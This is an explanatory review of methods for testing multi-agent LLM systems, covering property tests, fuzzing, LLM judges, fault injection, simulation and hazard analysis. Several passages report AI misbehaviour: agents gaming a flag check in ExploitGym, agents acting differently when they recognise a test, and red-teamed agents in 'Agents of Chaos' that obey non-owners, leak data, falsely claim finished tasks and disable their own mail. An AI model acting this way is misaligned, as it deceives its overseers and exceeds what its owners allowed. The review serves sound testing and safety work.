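Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding whether a behaviour is correct the oracle problem. Checking only the final answer can miss a harmful step. In the ExploitGym evaluation, for example, OpenAI's scorer checked whether an agent had submitted the right flag but not how the agent had obtained it. There may also be several acceptable answers, reached by different routes. Huo and colleagues note that the right answer can even depend on who is asking, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different explanations.

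Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, compared how often models gave the correct answer with how often they followed the correct procedure. They gave seven models tasks that required calling simple arithmetic tools in a set order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94 per cent of the time but passed only 15 per cent of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Some of these violations may be harmless, because the rules came from one reference trace per task and a model might have called two tools at once where the reference called them in turn. But the order often matters. For example, a medical agent makes a serious mistake if it recommends the right drug without checking whether it is dangerous for the patient.

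### Rules that every run must obey

A property-based test checks whether a rule holds on many automatically generated inputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for each input, only a rule that every acceptable output obeys. For the lamp shop's three agents, two such rules might be:

1. The team pays for each order number at most once.
2. At every point in the month, the team's total spending so far is at most $3,000.

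A program called a generator then creates hundreds of situations, with different sales files, supplier price lists and replies from the payment system, some of them late. After each run, the tester's code checks the trace against both rules.

Suppose in one run the buying agent drafts order 57, for 110 lamps at $10 each. The approval agent pays $1,100, but the confirmation is late. The buying agent has instructions to resend any order not confirmed within a minute, so it sends order 57 again. The approval agent pays again, because the repeat is the same size as the last order and therefore within the agent's 15 per cent limit.

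Every agent followed its instructions, so each would pass a check against its own rules. The team spent $2,200, within its budget, and its final message names a sensible supplier and quantity. It broke only the first rule. The tester could write that rule without foreseeing this sequence of events, because the rule only forbids the result.

A team that never orders anything obeys both rules, so the suite also needs a rule that requires useful work, such as placing an order when stock is about to run out and a supplier can deliver within the budget. Elkoussy and Perez had the same problem with a rule that every name and number in an answer must appear in the results of an earlier tool call. A refusal passes because it contains nothing to check. When they told the models to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals.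 *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes a similar problem in a benchmark of web tasks, where an agent can look compliant because it rarely gets far enough to break a policy.

### Changing the input and comparing the results

Some requirements concern how two runs relate to each other. If the shop lists the same suppliers in a different order, the team should still choose the same one. Metamorphic testing checks requirements of this kind by changing an input in a known way and comparing the results. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines the rule as an implication,

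Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where *f* is the system, *x₁* and *x₂* are the two inputs, *Rᵢ* is the relation between the inputs and *Rₒ* is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. Here *Rᵢ* is "the same suppliers in a different order" and *Rₒ* is "the same choice".

The tester doesn't have to know which supplier is best. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool for testing single models this way, and notes that testers can use many more test inputs because nobody has to label them with right answers.

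Randomness complicates the comparison. If the order of the list has no effect and the team picks Acme in 70 per cent of runs, two single runs will still disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The tester should therefore compare how often the team picks Acme under each order over many runs. If the team picks Acme in 70 of 100 runs when Acme comes first and in 45 of 100 when it comes second, chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in 1,000 tests.

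Other changes should move the result in a known direction. If Acme raises its prices and nothing else changes, the team should not choose Acme more often. Gupta compares the system's final state rather than the wording of the reply, so two descriptions of the same meeting should lead to the same booking even if the agent takes different steps.

A metamorphic test can't detect an error that both runs share. A team that always picks the most expensive supplier will pass the reordering test. The relation can also be wrong for some inputs. If two suppliers make identical offers, choosing whichever comes first does no harm, but it would fail the test.

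### Fuzzing

Test cases picked at random may be mostly ordinary. Fuzzing instead searches for unusual inputs, settings and tool responses that make a system fail, usually by altering earlier cases and keeping the alterations that produce new behaviour.

*FLARE* applies fuzzing to teams of agents. Its tool reads a team's code and prompts and uses a language model to write a specification of each agent's task, how the agents should use tools, the order in which they should speak and how the work should end. It then runs the team on various tasks while changing an agent's temperature, its underlying model or the order in which agents start, giving priority to changes that lead to new behaviour. One agent compares the logs with the specification, and a second reviews the first agent's findings.

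On 16 small open-source applications, the tool found 56 failures of agent behaviour and five crashes, while three older fuzzing tools found only two to six crashes each. In one application, four agents make short videos, and the director agent should end the work when the video is ready. A setting that stops any agent from speaking twice in a row prevented the director from ending the work, so the team got stuck in a loop. Testing the director alone would not have revealed this failure.

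Most of the failures, 41 of the 56, were less clearly caused by interaction between agents. In these, an agent did its own task wrongly or misused a tool, as when one analysed property in Milan instead of Rome. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that people can easily mistake any failure in such a system for one caused by interaction.

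The number of false alarms is also unclear. Human reviewers found 61 of the 64 parts of the specifications correct, but *FLARE* gives no such figure for the failure reports. With Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1, the tool reported 67 failures of agent behaviour instead of 56. The extra reports could be either real failures that GPT-4.1 missed, or mistakes by Gemini.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for security flaws in which text an attacker can influence passes from tool to tool until it reaches a dangerous operation. For example, an agent might copy text from a web page into a file and then run the file as a program. It found 365 flaws in 19 of 20 popular agent applications, and about 83 per cent of the flaws needed several tools in sequence. Each report includes the prompt, the tool calls and the evidence, so a developer can reproduce the flaw.

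### Checking the order of events

A trace check can enforce rules about order. Elkoussy and Perez write theirs in a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before or after what. One of their examples is

G(search → F cite),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". In words, every search must eventually lead to a citation.

Software can check some of these rules while the agents work. If the shop requires approval before payment, software can block an unapproved payment as soon as an agent attempts it. If the rule is that every payment must eventually lead to a delivery, software can't detect a violation until the run ends, because the lamps may still arrive before then. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked each violating call with a warning but let the agent repeat it, five of seven models followed the procedure better and two did slightly worse. Ending the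 run after repeated violations often made things worse, because the agent had no chance to recover.

A rule can only use what the trace contains. If the lamp shop's log records "paid Acme $1,100" twice but leaves out the order numbers, nobody can tell from the log whether the shop paid twice for one order or paid for two separate orders. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of trace checks depends as much on what the trace records as on which rules the notation can express.

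Many developers already inspect traces by eye, but according to Huo and colleagues, they rarely turn what they notice into automatic checks because the software for viewing traces is usually separate from the test suite. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) shows how to put trace checks into an ordinary test suite and replace the model with scripted replies, though its evidence comes from case studies without measurements.

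### A leak that no single agent can see

In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) studied group failures in which the relevant facts are spread across departments. In their main example, a research agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in "Titan", the code name of a secret project. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, mentions the fix in an email to them. The research agent is allowed to write the log, and the marketing agent has no way of knowing that the name is confidential.

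A check limited to the marketing agent's side can't reliably catch this, because the email would look the same if Titan were a public product. The rule "no confidential name leaves the company" applies to the group as a whole, and checking it requires information from both departments.

Wu and Gong's system tags each message with the source of its information. Before the marketing agent sends an email, a checking program asks the research department's checker whether the information may go to outsiders, and receives only a yes or no. The tag stays with the information even if an agent rewrites "Titan bug fix" as "stability improvements", which a search for the code name would miss.

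The system was tested on 200 invented cases, of which 160 broke a policy and 40 were legitimate. A GPT-5.4 judge that saw one action at a time caught 74 per cent of the violations with no false alarms, but it caught none of the 20 cases in which somebody could work out restricted information from patterns of activity. The cross-department check caught 96 per cent of the violations, including 19 of those 20.

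The cross-department check caught more violations, but its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 11 of the 40 legitimate cases. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in normal work, because Wu and Gong designed the legitimate cases to resemble violations. Professionals who reviewed 50 of the system's decisions guessed that it would block fewer than 2 per cent of legitimate operations, but nobody has measured this in a real company.

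### Language models as judges

Testers often use an LLM judge to check requirements that are hard to write as code, such as "promise the customer nothing the shop can't deliver". The judge in *ASEval* (2026) reads the whole trace, including the tool calls and their results, and grades it against descriptions of concrete actions. A judge that reads only the final reply uses less compute but may miss an important earlier step.

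Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, compared these approaches on a simulated customer-support desk. A fixed script handled 100 cases correctly. Software then produced 300 faulty versions of these runs, each with one change, so every label was known to be correct. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply stayed the same, for example when the agent paid a refund without checking whether the customer was entitled to it. In another 50, the agent stopped early, and in the last 50, the reply contained an invented promise. The table shows how many runs each checker flagged.

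| Checker | Faults that left the reply unchanged (of 200) | Early stops (of 50) | Invented promises (of 50) | Correct runs (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules in code | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger model, reads only the reply | 109 | 50 | 25 | 33 |
| Larger model, checks every step | 200 | 48 | 9 | 0 |
| Smaller model, checks every step | 197 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The reply-only judge can't have detected any of the faults in the first column, because it saw the same text as in the correct version. It flagged over half of them only because it flagged those replies whether or not there was a fault. The smaller model caught 99 per cent of all faults by flagging almost everything, so a tester who looked only at the share of faults caught would have chosen the worst judge in the table.

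The step-checking judge was excellent at checking procedure but poor at checking the reply. It caught one invented promise every time it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Both models were small by current standards, so a stronger judge might do better, but no judge can detect a fault if the material it reads contains no evidence of it.

Testers therefore need to calibrate a judge, which here means comparing its verdicts with labels they trust, usually from humans. Suppose humans label a sample of the lamp shop's runs, and the judge turns out to catch 90 per cent of the bad ones and to flag 10 per cent of the good ones. If it then flags 14 per cent of new runs, the true failure rate *p* satisfies

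0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.14, so p = 0.05.

In 1,000 runs, 45 of the judge's 140 alarms would be real and 95 false. This estimate holds only if the new runs resemble the labelled ones and the judge hasn't changed. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged 23 correct runs instead of 33.

Human labels can also improve the judge. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes AgentAuditor, a method that finds similar cases humans have already labelled and gives them to the judge as examples.

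### When the judge makes the same mistake as the agent

An agent and its judge may also have the shared weaknesses that Reid and colleagues warned about. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the judge will approve the mistake.

Mohammadi had the larger model handle 60 support cases and then judge its own work. The rules in code found faults in 13 runs, but the step-checking judge flagged only six of those runs. In the other seven, the agent looked up the order, took no further action, and wrote a reply that sounded as if it had solved the problem. This is consistent with a shared weakness but doesn't establish one, because no other model judged the same runs and the earlier test had not included early stops with such convincing replies.

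Asking the same judge several times does little to fix this. When Mohammadi took three verdicts from the larger model, the majority vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three verdicts were wrong. A judge from another company may miss different errors, but the tester has to check this on labelled cases. Rules in code don't share a model's misreadings, so they are better wherever a requirement is precise enough to write down.

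### Rules that nobody thought to write

A property suite can find only violations of specified rules. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types, because no rule covered those. Wu and Gong's system likewise can't enforce a policy that exists only in a document or in an employee's head.

Stricter rules fill some gaps but can cause false alarms. After seeing the results, Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that required a fixed sequence of tool calls. It caught all 50 faults of one type that the original rules had missed, and flagged none of the scripted correct runs. But it flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original rules. Some of these may have contained real faults, but many were probably acceptable runs that followed a different sequence from the script.

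The lamp shop could face the same choice. If the buying agent gives a resent order a new number, the rule against paying twice for one order number will miss the double payment. A rule against paying the same supplier the same amount twice in a day would catch it, but would also block a real repeat order.

Language models can suggest rules that the tester has missed. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used two model-based tools to write rules for testing ten ordinary programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's earlier reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. The tools can therefore find real bugs, but the study did not test them on multi-agent systems.

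A model that derives its rules from the system's own code and prompts, as in *FLARE*, may repeat the designers' omissions. If nobody at the lamp shop mentioned double payments, a specification based on the agents' instructions may omit them too. The judge in *ASEval* partly addresses this problem. It looks for the harm that a test was meant to provoke, and also gives each trace a general score for any other security problem. Because the general score is more open-ended, it depends more on the judge's opinion, so it needs calibration too.

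The objection applies even more strongly to conventional tests, because an expected output covers one case, whereas a rule against double payments covers every way of paying twice that the generator reaches. People also already know they need many of the missing rules. Huo and colleagues report that in open-source agent projects, only about 7 to 8 per cent of tests cover requirements such as security, speed and coping with failures, and most of those concern security.

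## Can simulation and deliberate faults reveal group failures before release?

A rule against double payments can catch the lamp shop's mistake only if a test run includes a late confirmation. A tester can simulate the agents' environment and delay the confirmation on purpose, instead of waiting for a late one to occur by chance.

### Simulating the whole system

A whole-system simulation places real agents in artificial surroundings. Reid and colleagues (2025) call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" and include in it the environment, the agents, the channels between them and the safeguards.

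For the lamp shop, the environment would contain suppliers that run out of stock and customers who buy less when prices rise. The tester can produce these events with handwritten rules, a predictive model or another language model. The agents should have the same models, prompts, tools and memory as in real use, because an agent with one extra tool is in effect a different agent. The channels must include the shared folder, or the simulation would miss the runaway orders. The safeguards include the 15 per cent limit and a stand-in for the human who handles larger orders.

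The tester can then change one thing at a time. Longer runs leave time for slow failures to appear. Adding buying agents might show how many it takes to clog a supplier's website. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shows whether the results depend on the exact wording. The tester can also alter the connections, for example by letting the approval agent read the sales file directly. Replacing the forecasting agent with a program that reports ten times the true demand shows whether any other agent flags the error.

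*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines how teams with different structures cope with clumsy or malicious agents. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional software agents across various network layouts. Being more reliable than simpler programs doesn't establish that such a group is reliable enough for any particular job.

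Each variation needs repeated runs, like any other test of agents. Reid and colleagues recommend disturbing the simulation to find rare failures, rather than repeating normal conditions many times.

### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing an error, delay or outage to see how a system responds. Engineers first used it on hardware, imitating faults in processors and memory, and later on networks and web services. Chaos engineering, which grew out of work at Netflix, extends the idea to live services while customers are using them. An engineer might switch off one server and check that films keep playing. Testing the live service has an advantage over testing a copy because it involves real traffic and real dependencies.

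Injecting faults is riskier with agents, because they can make payments and delete records. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a fault-injection tool that its developers intend only for test environments. The tool labels each faulty response so that engineers reading the logs don't mistake it for a real outage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers of agent systems to run fault-injection experiments at least monthly in *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*. It also advises them to write down in advance how much degradation they will accept and how quickly the system should recover.

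### A matched experiment, step by step

To find out what a fault did, a tester needs to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this comparison and tried it on two agents, a planner that writes a short plan and a coder that receives the plan and writes the program.

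The experiment starts with a baseline run, in which the tool records a trace of each model call and message with its timing. The tester then runs the same task again, but this time the tool holds the planner's message for one second before sending it. Both traces have the same structure, so the tester can compare them step by step, and the second trace marks where the delay occurred. Seyedghorban and colleagues define amplification as the extra running time divided by the length of the delay.

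They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In the two-agent team, delaying the message by one second lengthened the run by 1.3 seconds on average. They repeated the experiment with ChatDev, a larger system whose agents design, write and test software by talking to one another. The same delay added an average of 59 seconds there, but a median of only 6.6, so a few very long runs must have raised the average.

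Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the extra time to effects that spread through later conversations and model calls. Some of it may be ordinary variation, because two fault-free ChatDev runs on the same task can take different amounts of time. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much of the extra time could be ordinary variation.

When a tester alters a message's content instead of delaying it, the main question is whether the team notices and recovers. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures this with three rates. Suppose a tester alters a message in 100 runs. The team reacts to the problem in 60 of them, a detection rate of 60 per cent. It corrects the problem in 45 of those 60, a repair rate of 75 per cent, and completes the task in 30 of the 60, a final success rate of 50 per cent. In at least 15 runs, the team corrects the fault but still fails the task,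 perhaps because another agent has already acted on the altered message.

### When messages go wrong

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs that tested what happens when messages between agents are late, lost or damaged. The runs used 100 tasks in five areas: online shopping, website administration, an internet forum, software repair and office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash or one of two Qwen models.

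Each team had one of three layouts. In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, the worker gathers evidence, a verifier checks it and a final agent makes the decision. The second layout adds a bypass that also sends the worker's evidence straight to the final agent. In the third, a supervisor both instructs the worker and judges the evidence.

The main experiment compared fault-free runs with six kinds of fault. In one, the request for work never arrived. In the other five, the message carrying the worker's evidence was incomplete, altered, out of date, too late or missing. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2 per cent ended in a failed task.

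That figure covers only runs in which a fault occurred, so it is not a forecast for real use. If such a fault affected one run in 1,000, it would cause about 0.08 per cent of runs to fail. The scoring was also strict, because on some tasks a team with the right answer still failed if it did not support that answer with the expected evidence. In one forum task, a message lost three required pieces of evidence and the verifier accepted it anyway, so the run counted as a failure although the final answer was correct.

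Many failures gave no immediate warning. Zhou and colleagues had complete records for 8,335 failed runs, and 1,722 of them (20.7 per cent) had continued as if nothing was wrong. The share depended on the fault:

| Fault | Failures without an immediate warning |
|---|---|
| Evidence incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Evidence out of date | 10.0% |
| Request missing | 2.3% |
| Evidence missing or too late | 0% |

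A missing message usually stops the work, so somebody notices, but when a message is incomplete, the next agent carries on with it. Tests of single agents show a similar pattern. *AgentCheck* (2026), which describes a workbench for testing how agents respond to faulty tools, reports that five agent set-ups handled tool errors correctly about nine times in ten, but bad data only about half the time.

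Teams with the bypass succeeded in 53.0 per cent of the faulted runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for the chain and 3.2 per cent for teams with a supervisor. This difference reflects where the researchers put the faults as much as it reflects the layouts, because five of the six faults affected the one message that the bypass carries by another route. When a request or an earlier tool result went missing, the layouts differed by less than one percentage point. The result supports having a second route for important information, but it does not show that one layout is better in general.

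Teams could also recover if they had another chance to get the information. In the administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which a table of results never reached the chain or the supervised team. In 82 of these runs the agents later received another table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which they didn't receive another table all failed.

On a matched set of faulted runs, adding the bypass rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of failures, while switching to a different model rescued between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent. However, the bypass barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 per cent of runs with the chain and 16.6 per cent with the bypass, so they made up over half of the failures that remained.

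The damage also depended on the task. With the bypass in place, altered evidence caused failures in 99.6 per cent of shopping runs but only 3.1 per cent of software repairs. Incomplete evidence caused failures in 53.0 per cent of shopping runs and all software repairs.

### Protections for different faults

Zhou and colleagues then tested two protections in 1,098 further runs. One resends messages that don't arrive and ignores duplicates. It raised the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent when messages went missing or arrived twice, but did little when their content was wrong. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't. This raised the success rate from 55.6 to 100 per cent when evidence was incomplete.

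Of the 106 runs that failed without protection, resending fixed 72 and checking fixed only the other 34. A team with just one of these protections is still exposed to the other kind of fault.

Checking helps only if the team can get good evidence. In one test with the chain, both protections together rescued all 18 runs when only the first evidence message was corrupt, but none when the same fault also affected the replacement. Another copy of a corrupted message is also corrupt, so the agent has to go back to the source.

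Checking can also help when the final answer is right. In one test, every unprotected run with the bypass succeeded, but an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2 per cent of them. Checking removed these mistakes without changing the success rate, so a tester who counted only final successes would have missed the benefit.

### How the fault benchmarks compare

Other researchers disturb different parts of a system. Besides rewording requests, Gupta's ReliabilityBench injects faults into tools. AgentChaos, a tool from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), changes the replies that agents receive from their language models. *MAS-FIRE* covers 15 kinds of fault, from an invented fact to a message that goes to the wrong agent. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) use faults to test a software layer that finds and replaces failing agents.

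| Source | What it tests | What it disturbs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Single agents on 20 tasks | Tools: timeouts, refused requests, partial data | Success and recovery |
| AgentChaos | Four teams and one single agent | Model replies: errors, delays, cut-off or garbled text | Fall in success rate |
| Jia and colleagues | Three teams | Prompts, agents' outputs and message routes | Share of previously solved tasks still solved; recovery |
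| Lee and colleagues | A protective layer and seven other methods | Stopped agents, scrambled prompts and outputs | Accuracy; share of affected agents found |

Gupta compared a simple agent with one that reflects on its mistakes before trying again. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 per cent) and the reflective one from 35 of 52 (67 per cent). With so few faults, the gap could easily be due to chance. ReliabilityBench tests single agents, so it can't show whether a fault spreads from one agent to another.

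In AgentChaos, the worst-affected team was a pipeline in which agents write a program in successive stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, faults lowered its success on a standard programming test by 49 percentage points, compared with 18 to 24 points for the other three teams. The pipeline was the most fragile team with all four models, but the order of the others varied. A team whose agents debate was the second most fragile with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least fragile with GPT-5.2. These figures, from the project's web page, contradict its statement that the teams rank in the same order with every model.

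The most damaging fault in AgentChaos was a reply cut off partway through, which was correctly diagnosed in only 4.3 per cent of cases. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings on incomplete messages.

Jia and colleagues also found a case where a more capable model made a team more fragile. One of their teams answers questions about tables, and a judge agent checks each answer. When the researchers told the judge to trust every answer, the team running on GPT-5 solved only 6.3 per cent of the tasks it had solved before. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, the team still solved 70.6 per cent, because the judge often ignored the instruction and checked the answers anyway. GPT-5 did what the instruction required, so the result is better evidence of the danger of a bad instruction than of a defect in the model.

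Smaller differences in *MAS-FIRE* are harder to interpret because each team attempted each task only once per condition. One of the three teams solved only 37.8 per cent of its tasks to begin with, even on GPT-5, so some of the apparent damage to its performance may be ordinary variation. The teams also worked on different kinds of task, so it is difficult to attribute differences between them to their layout.

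Lee and colleagues give every agent a companion program that checks its work against its role. If an agent stops responding or repeatedly fails the check, another agent creates a replacement. On one set of programming tasks, accuracy fell only from 75 to 71 per cent when the researchers stopped agents at random. With an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which adds agents that challenge and inspect the others' work, accuracy fell from 68 to 4 per cent. That method only corrects text, so it is of little use when the agent that should produce the text has stopped.

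The protective layer found every stopped agent, which is relatively easy because a stopped agent doesn't reply. It found about 80 to 95 per cent of the agents with scrambled prompts. Lee and colleagues do not report how often it flagged a healthy agent, so we can't tell from these figures alone how well it distinguishes faulty agents from healthy ones. Lee and colleagues also assume that the companion programs and the agent that makes replacements never fail, so a tester who adopts such a layer should inject faults into it too.

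Detecting a failure is easier than identifying the fault behind it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) injected ten types of fault into five systems and asked language models to identify the fault from the trace. The best model named the right type in 24.8 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Giving models the matching fault-free trace helped a lot with some faults, but not when a safeguard had wrongly let a request through. A test environment can supply such a trace, but an engineer investigating a real failure usually won't have one.

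### Six agents and twenty researchers

Fault injection covers only the disturbances a tester thinks of. In red teaming, people deliberately look for ways to make a system fail, and can change their approach as they learn. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues red-teamed six agents in February 2026. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, memory files it could edit, and access to email and group chats.

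Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information and passed unsafe practices to one another. Several reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had given it. It lost access to its mail and had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

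Each of these cases shows that a failure can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates. They chose what to try, concentrated on weaknesses and did not make a fixed number of comparable attempts. A company therefore can't use the ten breaches in two weeks to predict how many to expect in a year of normal use. It also can't use the study to rank the two models, because their agents worked on different chat servers for different owners.

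The software's makers warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, but anyone in the study could write to one. This makes the results weaker evidence about careful deployments, although not every business will follow the advice.

The live setting also exposed ordinary problems. An agent instructed to check its email and reply when appropriate kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. A simulation that delivered one new message at a time would have missed this.

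### Will the results hold outside the test?

Reid and colleagues list several simplifications that make a simulation practical but less like real use. A test with three tools can't show that an agent chooses badly among thirty. A short run can miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another. Tests that use only tidy, structured inputs miss problems with scanned invoices and rambling emails.

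Simulated people are another weak point. If a language model plays the lamp shop's suppliers, they may be more patient and consistent than real ones. They may also misread an order in the same way as the buying agent, so neither side notices the mistake.

Adding detail doesn't necessarily solve this, because a detailed simulation may resemble a lamp shop without matching this one. The tester has to decide how often suppliers change their prices, how long confirmations take, and how often a price change and a slow confirmation happen on the same day. The shop's records can supply some of these numbers, but a new kind of business has no records.

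Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are in a test. OpenAI's agents did so in the ExploitGym evaluation, when they tried to fool a check that did not exist. An agent might follow rules more carefully because it expects to be graded, or take more risks because it assumes that nothing in the test is real.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a buying agent breaks a spending rule in 5 per cent of runs that it treats as real and 0.5 per cent of runs that it treats as a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of the simulated runs as tests, the tester observes a rate of

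0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%,

less than a third of the rate in real use. In a team, one agent's suspicion can reach the others. If each of ten agents independently has a 20 per cent chance of recognising the test and tells the rest, the whole team finds out in about 89 per cent of runs.

A tester can search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, and compare runs with and without such remarks. But Reid and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so an agent that never mentions a test might still respond to signs of one. Using real past orders and realistic delays would remove some of these signs.

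### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for these differences with a safety factor. If a failure occurs at a rate *p* in the simulation, the estimated rate in real use is

*p* × *n*,

where *n* is small for a well-tested simulation of a limited setting and large for a simulation of something complicated.

Suppose the lamp shop's agents place a wrong order in 1 per cent of simulated runs, and the owner will accept up to 5 per cent. If the factor *n* is 3, the estimate is 3 per cent and the system passes, but if *n* is 10, the estimate is 10 per cent and it fails. The decision depends entirely on *n*, and Reid and colleagues offer no data or formula for choosing it. They in effect advise using a larger number when confidence is lower, which at least makes the tester state an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden.

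If the simulation produces no failures, the formula gives zero whatever the factor. The tester can instead multiply the upper confidence limit on the failure rate. After 300 clean runs that limit is about 1 per cent, so a factor of 3 gives 3 per cent. This doesn't help with a failure that the simulation leaves out, such as one that occurs only when a supplier changes its currency.

The communication study suggests that no single factor will suit every task. With the same layout and models, altered evidence made shopping runs fail about 32 times as often as software repairs. A failure rate can therefore change greatly when agents use the same kind of information for a different purpose. Both were test settings, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between a simulation and real use.

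To choose *n* from evidence, a tester would need failure rates for the same system in simulation and in real use. Suppose the shop finds three orders with the wrong quantity in 300 simulated runs and six in its first 200 real orders. The rates of 1 and 3 per cent suggest a factor of 3, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 12. The shop would need many more failures to narrow that interval. A factor based on wrong quantities might also be wrong for double payments, because the simulation could model demand realistically but not the payment system.

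## How can risk be managed when tests before release are not enough?

The lamp shop can't test every situation its agents will meet, and its simulation may differ from real trade in ways nobody has measured. Before running any tests, the shop can search the design for dangerous interactions. Later, it can release the system gradually and keep watching how the agents behave as a group.

### Hazard analysis before the first test

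Car ferries on the coast of Washington State once came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off them. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferry's motion triggered the device even though nothing had broken down. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses this case to introduce system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding ways a system can cause harm even when no component has failed.

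Older methods, such as failure modes and effects analysis, examine how each component might fail and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas explain that this works only if components behave the same alone as together and no feedback loops connect them. Both conditions can fail when agents interact. The sepsis teams behaved differently from single agents, and the lamp shop's orders grew through a feedback loop.

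STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an agent, takes actions that affect a process and receives feedback about the results. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps that the shop could apply to its forecasting, buying and approval agents.

The analyst starts by naming the losses to prevent and the states of the whole system, called hazards, that can lead to them. One loss for the shop is money tied up in lamps that nobody buys. The matching hazard is having more lamps on order than the shop can sell.

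The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The owner sets the approval agent's limits, the approval agent releases or blocks the buying agent's orders, and the buying agent instructs suppliers. Feedback comes through sales records, delivery notes and payment confirmations. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers say that any controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The approval agent has a goal and can act, but its only model of normal demand is the size of the last order, and it never receives the sales figures.

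In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. The Google engineers give four possibilities, applied here to approving an order:

| Problem with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent doesn't approve an order when the shop is about to run out |
| Wrong | It approves more lamps than the shop can sell |
| Badly timed | It approves a repeat order before the first payment confirmation arrives |
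| Too short or too long | It lets a standing weekly order continue after demand has fallen |

Finally, the analyst looks for ways each unsafe action could come about. The approval agent could let an oversized order through because it ignores its limit or because its feedback is wrong. If it compares each order only with the last one, orders can grow by 10 per cent a round without breaking the 15 per cent limit. The shop could find this flaw without running the agents, and fix it by having the approval agent compare orders with sales from the till. With sales of 100 lamps, the limit would be 115, and the agent would block the second order, for 121.

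Google had a similar problem in 2021. One of its programs reduces the computing quota of services that don't use all of theirs. The program received far too low a usage figure for an important service and, working as designed, calculated a quota that the service could not run on. The cut was due to take effect only after several weeks, so that someone could intervene. But nobody received notice of it, and it eventually caused a major outage.

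The Google engineers' USENIX article reports that STPA has revealed similar problems in many of the company's systems. Each analysis took weeks of engineering time, and together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios before an outage occurred. The article does not compare outage rates with and without STPA, so the number of outages it prevented is unknown.

Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim for STPA, reporting that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. However, they are the method's leading advocates. The results also depend on who does the analysis. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that STPA's reliance on expert opinion can make its findings inconsistent or biased. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe auditing a government-funded analysis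 that disappointed its sponsor even though a very talented team had carried it out.

### What analysts have found in AI agents

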